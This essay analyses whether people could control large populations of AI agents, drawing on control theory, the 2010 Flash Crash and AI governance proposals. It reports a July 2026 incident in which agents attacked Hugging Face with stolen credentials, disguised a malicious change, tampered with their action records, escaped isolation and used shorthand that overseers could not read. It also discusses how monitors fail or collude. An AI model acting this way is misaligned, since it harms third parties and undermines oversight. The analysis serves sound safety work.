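Suppose eight kinds of disturbance can affect a system, and a controller has two possible responses. Suppose also that under either response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Then at most two disturbances can end in the same outcome, one for each response, so the eight disturbances must lead to at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes, however well the controller chooses its responses.

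If there are *D* kinds of disturbance and *R* responses, the number of different outcomes is at least *D*/*R*. A controller facing eight kinds of disturbance therefore needs at least eight responses to produce the same outcome every time. Even eight may not be enough, because they might be the wrong eight or the controller might use them at the wrong times.

This is less strict than Danny Hillis's version of the law, which requires a controller to have as many states as the thing it controls. If four of the outcomes are acceptable, two responses may be enough for eight disturbances. Many disturbances also have the same effect, contrary to the assumption above. An open window, a cold night and a departing crowd all make a room colder, and a thermostat can respond to all three by turning on the heating. The number of responses a controller needs depends on how many differences among the disturbances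 require a different response, which may be far fewer than the system's possible states.

Controllers can also act together. Three controllers with two responses each then have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint responses, which could be enough to counter all eight disturbances. So even if no single person or AI could control an AI civilisation, Ashby's law gives little reason to think that a large group of people, or of people and AIs, could not.

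The law is more worrying for a system that keeps producing new kinds of disturbance. Chin and colleagues point out that norms and beliefs in a social system can change without its designers noticing, so responses that are sufficient today may not be tomorrow. Agents that rewrite their own rules and tools could make existing responses inadequate much faster. A controller would then need to be able to develop new responses as well as use old ones.

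### Whether a controller needs a model

A theorem that Ashby and Roger Conant proved in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* seems to support step 3. If a controller has to contain a model, and nobody can build a model that predicts an AI civilisation, then nobody could control one well.

The theorem is about a regulator whose responses, together with the state of the system, determine an outcome. A regulator is *good* if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives response A and sometimes response B to the same state. If A and B lead to different outcomes, it could always reduce the entropy by sticking to one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary. So the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

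This is all that "model" means in the proof, so critics object that it establishes much less than the title suggests. The regulator needs a consistent rule for turning states into responses, but it need not represent how the system works or forecast what it will do next. A thermostat's rule for when to heat or cool would count as a model. If one response were best in every state, a switch stuck in that position would count too. And since the theorem defines good regulation only by how little the outcomes vary, a heater that always brought the room to exactly 50 degrees would be a good regulator, whether or not anyone wanted that temperature.

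Chin and colleagues use the theorem to support a stronger claim, that decision-makers need a good model of their surroundings and of how their actions will affect them, including in the future. The proof doesn't establish this, but it is often true because some responses take a long time to prepare. A country that needs ten years to build a power station can't wait for a shortage before it starts, so it has to forecast demand. Step 3 is more plausible for decisions like this than for those people can revise every minute.

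### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, many automated traders have together produced an event that nobody had planned. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already falling dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) reports the investigation of the crash by staff of the two responsible regulators.

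Much of the selling was in the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began using a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High trading volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell in a fraction of a second, traded about 140,000 contracts while selling only about 2,000 to reduce their own holdings. Many contracts passed from one firm to another and back. The program reacted to this volume like any other. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next, and if 50,000 did, 4,500. The program had a loop of sensing, deciding and acting,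 but it sensed the wrong thing. High volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large sale, as the regulators' staffs concluded in a passage reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010).

The E-Mini fell by about 5% in less than five minutes, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. Selling pressure then eased, buyers became more interested, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to an extract from the staff report in Mother Jones (2010).

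The safeguard's designers only had to know that a fall in price can set off automatic sales that cause a further fall, and that a pause might break the chain. They did not have to foresee that day's events. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, so the pause did not work by stopping the program. This suggests that the market had mainly lacked buyers, and that the pause gave them time to come back.

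The market recovered without anyone needing to agree on what had caused the crash. The explanation was still changing five years later, when US authorities alleged that a trader in London had contributed to the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel.

The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though one crash can't prove it. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which included several leading economists, concluded that the pause "worked effectively". CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, also credited the pause with a rally that restored equilibrium in the share markets. CME had an obvious interest in saying so, and the trouble in shares continued after 2:45. Firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had paused their systems, partly because they did not understand what was happening. Trading in many individual shares broke down, and some sold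 for a penny.

The market-wide controls did not help. They depended on the Dow Jones index, and under the rules at the time, even a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. did not stop trading. Within weeks, regulators and exchanges introduced a pause of at least five minutes for any large company's share that moved by 10% within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could then stop trading in a share, so the Committee recommended price limits as an additional safeguard. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people kept control of the rules even though they briefly lost control of prices.

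The Committee also doubted that five seconds would always be enough. If bad news caused the fall, traders' systems might shut down until senior staff had checked and restarted them. The exchange could then pause repeatedly with only algorithms to respond. The pause worked in May 2010 partly because all trading in the contract went through a single exchange and outside buyers were ready to return. A population of AI agents with many owners might have no single place where it could be paused and no outsiders ready to step in.

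### When feedback fails

The thermostat and the exchange could correct errors after they appeared. At least six conditions can prevent such correction, and unpredictability is much more dangerous where they apply.

Events may move faster than the correction. Suppose the thermostat still corrects half of the measured error each minute, but its readings are three minutes old. If the room has been one degree too warm for several minutes and nothing else disturbs it, the thermostat overshoots until the room is 1.25 degrees too cold, then 1.5 degrees too warm, then about 1.8 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. An AI population could likewise change faster than human overseers can correct it. In July 2026, most of the agents active on OpenAI's main message board joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours. People can slow a system down, as the exchange did, or let software make the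 corrections. Software inside the system can work as fast as the agents do, so this condition is more of a problem for humans than for the parts.

A controller corrects only what it can sense, and some effects may go unmeasured. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that decides which routes to cut using data from its timetable app. Older passengers rarely use the app, so the company could cut their routes and see nothing wrong in its figures. Similarly, an overseer that tracked only how much work the agents finished and what it cost might miss a slow decline in something else. A forecast could help by suggesting what else to measure.

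Harm may be irreversible. After the Flash Crash, exchanges could cancel trades that were clearly mistaken, but deaths can't be reversed. Feedback helps people learn from errors, so it is little use against an error that leaves nobody to learn from it. Even a small yearly risk of an unrecoverable disaster accumulates over time. If the risk is 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. People can sometimes avoid such harm without predicting it in detail, just as a bank can limit withdrawals without knowing which customer's card a thief will steal. But people need to know in advance which kinds of action are dangerous.

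Agents may fail together, as copies of one model can, and overwhelm whoever has to repair them. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on any day, and a team can repair 20 a day. The team will almost always cope if the agents fail independently, but if they all fail together, then on about one day in 100 all 1,000 will need repair, which will take the team 50 days. Ashby's law applies here too, because a controller that can handle any one disturbance may be unable to handle them all at once.

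People may depend on the system too much to stop it. Suppose a warning suggests that there is a probability *p* of a disaster costing *H*, and that a shutdown would certainly prevent it at a cost of *C*. Leaving aside other considerations, people should stop the system if

*pH* > *C*

Suppose the disaster would cost 1,000 units. If a shutdown costs 10, a 1% risk of disaster is enough to justify it, but if the economy has come to rely on the system and a shutdown costs 500, the risk has to reach 50%. Five seconds without trading in one contract cost very little, which is why a machine could make the decision alone. The ability to switch off an AI civilisation would be much less useful if nobody dared to use it. Dependence can also leave people with fewer alternatives, since organisations may dismiss the staff who could have done the work, and those who remain may lose their skills without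 practice.

Finally, the system may push consistently against human aims. If a thermostat can cool a room by at most one degree per minute and something heats it by 1.2, the room warms by 0.2 degrees per minute. The rise is predictable, but the thermostat is too weak to stop it. An intelligent opponent is worse, because it can look for gaps. Chin and colleagues describe a security guard who checks one entrance every three minutes, leaving it unwatched for two and a half minutes each time. If the only danger is a door that blows open, the gap might not matter for years, but a burglar who knows about it can use it every time. Opposition can also arise without intent, since selection among agents can favour whatever inspections miss.

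These conditions suggest a narrower version of step 3 that is much easier to defend: a part cannot reliably steer the system if it can neither foresee serious harm nor detect and correct that harm before the damage becomes lasting. Evidence of unpredictability is then not enough to show that humans would lose control. Someone who argues for loss of control must also show that an AI civilisation would meet at least some of the conditions, in parts of the system that matter. Speed and dependence seem the most likely conditions to be met, since companies use AI agents to get work done quickly and with fewer people. Whether harm would be irreversible depends more on what the agents can access.

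### Losing control of something foreseeable

People can also lose control of a process they predict well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without any hostile AI or sudden leap in ability. The paper argues that current trends and incentives could naturally lead to this loss, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

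Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income, and the share falls by two percentage points a year as companies replace workers with AI. Everyone can see that it will be down to 20% in 20 years. But each company saves money by replacing its workers, and would lose business to competitors if it refused. As the government comes to rely less on workers' taxes, it has less need to keep them satisfied, and strikes have less effect. People lose control of this process even though it is predictable, because nobody who could stop it has enough reason to do so alone.

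Of the four requirements, alignment is the main one that fails here. The companies and the state are subsystems of a society that is supposed to serve its members, but their incentives lead them away from that goal. A better forecast would not fix the incentives, although it might persuade people to act earlier. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would require international coordination, regulation, much new research and ways to strengthen human influence directly.

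So prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. But this scenario's forecast that people will gradually lose influence may be less secure than it looks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or a financial crisis might interrupt it, and people could then take back control or lose it much more suddenly. Either would make events harder to predict, but the argument about incentives would still apply for as long as progress continued.

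### Yampolskiy's case that advanced AI is uncontrollable

Roman Yampolskiy also argues that people can't predict the specific actions of a smarter AI, but his conclusion is much stronger than that of any of these arguments. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution. He thinks people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that anything less is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

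By Yampolskiy's standard, nobody controls very much. Chin and colleagues argue that no person or organisation can have absolute control, because goals are never certain, loops can break and no system can counter every possible disturbance. A lorry driver who is 99.99% likely to arrive safely is in control of the journey in the ordinary sense, but not in Yampolskiy's. His demand for perfection is more reasonable for irreversible harm, since even a small annual risk of extinction becomes large over a long enough time. But the total risk stays small if the annual risk falls fast enough. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. People may therefore not need perfect safety at any time, as long as they keep improving it quickly enough.

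Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even in principle. He considers this a serious gap because computer scientists normally check whether a problem can be solved before they work on it. The missing proof is a good reason for caution, but not evidence of impossibility. Nobody has proved that people can control a national economy or an epidemic either, yet they have controlled both to some extent. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy answers that he is offering rigorous arguments and, where possible, proofs.

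Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that anyone who could control such a system could also deal with easier ones. This may be right, but a proof that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would leave open whether people could control 30,000 agents of roughly today's ability. He accepts that some systems are fully controllable, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves the cases in between for later work.

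He discusses populations of AIs only briefly. He says that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, so if one can't be made safe, there is no need to analyse a world with many. This is reasonable if each of them is a superintelligence. But an AI civilisation might instead consist of agents that people can control individually, and an impossibility result about a single superintelligence does not establish whether people could also control what those agents do together.

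## Whether AI overseers and rules could make up for it

Step 4 of the argument is that humans can act on an AI civilisation only through its parts. If no part understands the whole, people who depend on the parts for information may understand it no better than the agents do. But people might build AI overseers that spot trouble without understanding everything. People could also limit how agents connect, trade and pay one another, which might work even if nobody understood the agents.

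### AI models as investigators

The main argument for AI overseers is that they can read far more than people can. To investigate the July 2026 incident, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, the set held about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. OpenAI eventually let the investigators put 400 million tokens a minute through its models. At that rate, the models could read the whole set in under seven minutes.

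The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part in the incident. According to Mother Jones, one investigator half-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators say doing the work by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand. The investigators did not have time to read much of what some searches found, so even an AI overseer that reads everything can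 leave people with more reports than they can read.

Some of the errors were errors of judgement. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. An overseer with this habit could read every message in an AI civilisation and see nothing wrong with a harmful project that all the agents had agreed on.

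### Whether people could trust the overseer

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol was deliberately misleading them. Its agents had knowingly taken part in unauthorised activity in July, and reading about that might have made the analysis agents more likely to collude with them. The investigators noticed no specific lies but were not confident they would have caught one. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks future investigators probably won't be so fortunate. The investigators also needed a version of the model without its usual filters on hacking-related material, so an overseer may need fewer safeguards than the agents it watches.

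The investigators could check some of the work against known answers. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the analysis agents helped to build a method for estimating it. The investigators tested the method on about 139,000 actions whose times they knew. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the test favoured stretches of transcript where many times were already known. Nobody had known answers for checking whether an agent had been deceptive.

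A second layer of overseers could check the first. If each overseer can watch 100 others, 300 could watch 30,000 agents, three more could watch the 300, and one person could watch the three. But if each of the two AI layers passes on only 90% of the serious problems it receives, about 81% reach the person. If all the overseers are copies of one model, a problem that the model fails to recognise reaches nobody, so it would help to use different models in different layers.

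Overseers can also change the behaviour they are watching. In July, most of the group changed course just because they expected a check on their transcripts. The agents tried to alter the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which remained useful to the investigators. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. If they are right, companies could help keep the reasoning informative by not rewarding or punishing agents for what they write there, but would give up one way of correcting the agents.

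### Watching for named kinds of trouble

A defender of AI overseers can reply that an overseer doesn't have to predict the whole system, just as a smoke alarm doesn't have to forecast fires to be useful. After the event, Wijk and colleagues ran 12 searches over all the transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents without benefiting from it. One search produced the estimate that about 700 agents had joined the attack. An overseer could run similar searches while the agents were working.

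It is difficult to know what to search for. An early search for deception missed agents' tampering with the records of their own actions. The investigators discovered it in follow-up work, wrote a search for it, and found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts. The estimated share of agents that had been interested in such tampering also depended on the definition used. It was about 20% under a narrow definition and around 50% under some looser ones.

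Searches can also reveal things by accident. A search for attempts to delete messages revealed a way of communicating that the search for unauthorised communication had missed. The investigators also asked an agent to look for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but it found some real conflicts between agents. An overseer would probably do best to combine many overlapping searches with some open-ended reading.

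False alarms are another problem. Suppose ten agents out of 30,000 start an unauthorised project, and an overseer catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then raises about 300 false alarms, and only about 3% of its flags are correct.

Trouble involving a large group may be easier to detect. If 200 agents joined the project, the number of flags would rise from about 300 to 480, while chance alone would rarely change it by more than 35. The overseer could raise the alarm without knowing which flags were correct or what the agents were doing. This assumes that false alarms are independent. A software update that confused the overseer about thousands of agents at once could cause a similar jump.

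AI overseers could therefore help a lot where feedback fails because events move too fast, if people let them act as well as report. They help less with effects that nobody measures, because in most cases somebody still has to think of what to look for.

### Messages that people cannot read

Overseers and people also need to understand what agents tell one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, lists possible failures that include communication drifting beyond human understanding and oversight becoming overloaded before humans can intervene.

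The July agents' messages were already hard for people to follow. The first one on the main board contained only the task's name, the number of the flaw, and the phrases "no consumer" and "seek idea". The agent meant that nothing else in the program used the data the flaw affected, so it was stuck and wanted suggestions. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, perhaps because copies of the same model on similar tasks already shared much of it. But the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name, and they never worked out what some phrases meant.

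The agents probably used much of this shorthand simply because they had to fit their messages into folder names. One convention, starting messages with "zz" to put them at the top of a reverse alphabetical list, even made it easy for the investigators to pick out about 1.2 million relevant entries from some 20 million.

A company could require its agents to use plain language and block any message that wasn't in it. This would make harmful effects easier to notice, but it would also make messages longer and use more computing. To test the rule, the company could show people a sample of messages each month and ask them to predict what the recipients would do next. If their predictions got worse, the agents' language might be drifting. Agents can still lie in plain language, and Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not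 last.

Who could enforce such a rule depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues describe three situations. Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs all the agents and can impose any format. Under *federated governance*, several organisations share an environment and have to agree on the rules. In *open environments*, such as the public internet, there is no central authority. A single organisation has fewer controls available in each situation than in the one before.

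### Rules that no agent has to understand

Some ways of steering a system do not go through its parts. For example, a payment system that blocks transfers above a certain size limits what every agent can do, but it is not a part in the sense used in steps 2 and 3, because it can't form expectations. If people keep control of such systems, step 4 is too strong.

In their essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that people should work on the conditions and incentives for interaction between AI agents as seriously as on the agents themselves. By "unruly swarms", they mean populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning the agents one at a time. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Well-behaved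 AI agents could lose out in the same way.

A fine could solve the problem of the boats. If the catch is worth 100 and inspectors detect one offender in five, any fine above 500 makes ignoring the warning unprofitable on average. This works without predicting which boats will offend, but the inspectors must know who owns them.

### Identity and liability

A similar rule for agents would give each one a registered identity and make its owner pay for the harm it does. This would address another condition for losing control, a persistent push against human aims, because owners would gain less from harmful agents. Registration would also make harm easier to trace. The July agents chose their own names, and the investigators were unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent until they had nearly complete records.

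Liability works less well when the harm comes from the combined effect of many deals. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that nobody authorises the prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of agents' deals, even though someone authorises each deal. In one simulated market, simple pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. In another study, agents running on language models did the same. A court could examine each agent's instructions and find no agreement to punish.

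Victims may also fail to notice their losses. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell things for 69 employees. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. Those with the weaker model got worse deals but gave them almost the same fairness ratings as everyone else. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $38 with the weaker model and $65 with the stronger one. A regulator could detect this disadvantage by repeating sales with different agents, but an individual customer could not.

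Courts and regulators would have to enforce liability, and the European Union's AI Act shows how hard that could be. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act does not suit agents well. Most of its main obligations cover only "high-risk" systems, and many agents are not in that category. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. Responsibility is also divided among the company that develops a model, the company that builds an agent from it and the company that uses the agent. Making the company that uses the agent liable for everything would be simpler, but it might discourage useful agents, and it would do little about owners who are bankrupt or out of reach abroad.

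### Limits on speed and connection

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". The number seems to be Davenport's own judgement. If 30,000 agents were split into separate groups of ten, they would form 135,000 pairs instead of about 450 million.

A milder rule would limit how many others each agent may contact. Suppose each agent that adopts an idea passes it on to *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, the average number of agents the idea reaches is

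1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

which is five when *R* is 0.8. When *R* is 1.2, the idea can spread to thousands. Cutting each agent's contacts by a third could reduce *R* from 1.2 to 0.8. This would make it less likely that many agents fail together, even because of an idea that nobody had foreseen. But the rule would treat good ideas in the same way, so a useful discovery would also reach about five agents.

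Delaying messages between agents would help when events move faster than people can correct them. If a project doubles its membership every half hour, it grows from one agent to about 1,000 in five hours, perhaps while the staff are asleep. If every message took two hours to arrive, the same growth would take at least 20 hours. But a job that needed 50 messages in sequence would take at least 100 hours. A company could limit this slowdown by delaying only messages between groups of agents.

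Companies have strong reasons to resist such limits. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous maths problem in a few days. A company that restricted its own agents could lose business to rivals that did not, so a regulator would probably have to restrict every company and inspect its systems. The limits would also have to work in practice, and the July agents got past their isolation through a service they all used to install software.

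### Separate markets

Another option is to let agents trade freely with each other but limit their dealings with everyone else. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues call the emerging markets between agents a "sandbox economy". According to Baronchelli, they warn that on the present course this economy will arise by accident and spill over into the human economy.

A deliberate barrier between the agents' market and the rest of the economy could limit the damage. If each of 10,000 agents could spend at most $50 a day outside the market, their total outside spending couldn't exceed $500,000 a day, whatever happened inside. The banks or payment companies connecting the two could enforce the limit. People could also close the market without stopping the rest of the economy, as long as they hadn't come to rely on it.

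A barrier would make agents less useful. An agent that can't spend much outside its own market can't order parts for a factory or charter a ship. A spending limit also wouldn't stop information, such as a false rumour, from crossing the barrier, since agents can share it without spending anything.

### Circuit breakers

An automatic pause, like the one that interrupted the Flash Crash, gives slower overseers time to catch up. A company could pause its own agents, and a cloud provider could pause agents belonging to many owners, but only those running on its machines. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in financial markets. For example, one body could decide when to pause agents, and another could hear complaints from people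 harmed by a pause.

False alarms could be harmful. If 1,000 markets each had a circuit breaker that checked conditions every minute and wrongly paused trading once in a million checks, there would be about 526 unnecessary pauses a year. These would hardly matter if each one stopped a single market for five seconds, but they could be dangerous if hospitals relied on those markets for urgent supplies.

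A pause also can't undo harm, and the agents may resume what they were doing when it ends. New agents may take over a group's shared records, as happened with the July message board. Deleting the records might prevent this, but it would destroy evidence. OpenAI erased all the messages on the earlier board on 6 July, and Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date. Operators would therefore need to keep a copy that the agents could not reach.
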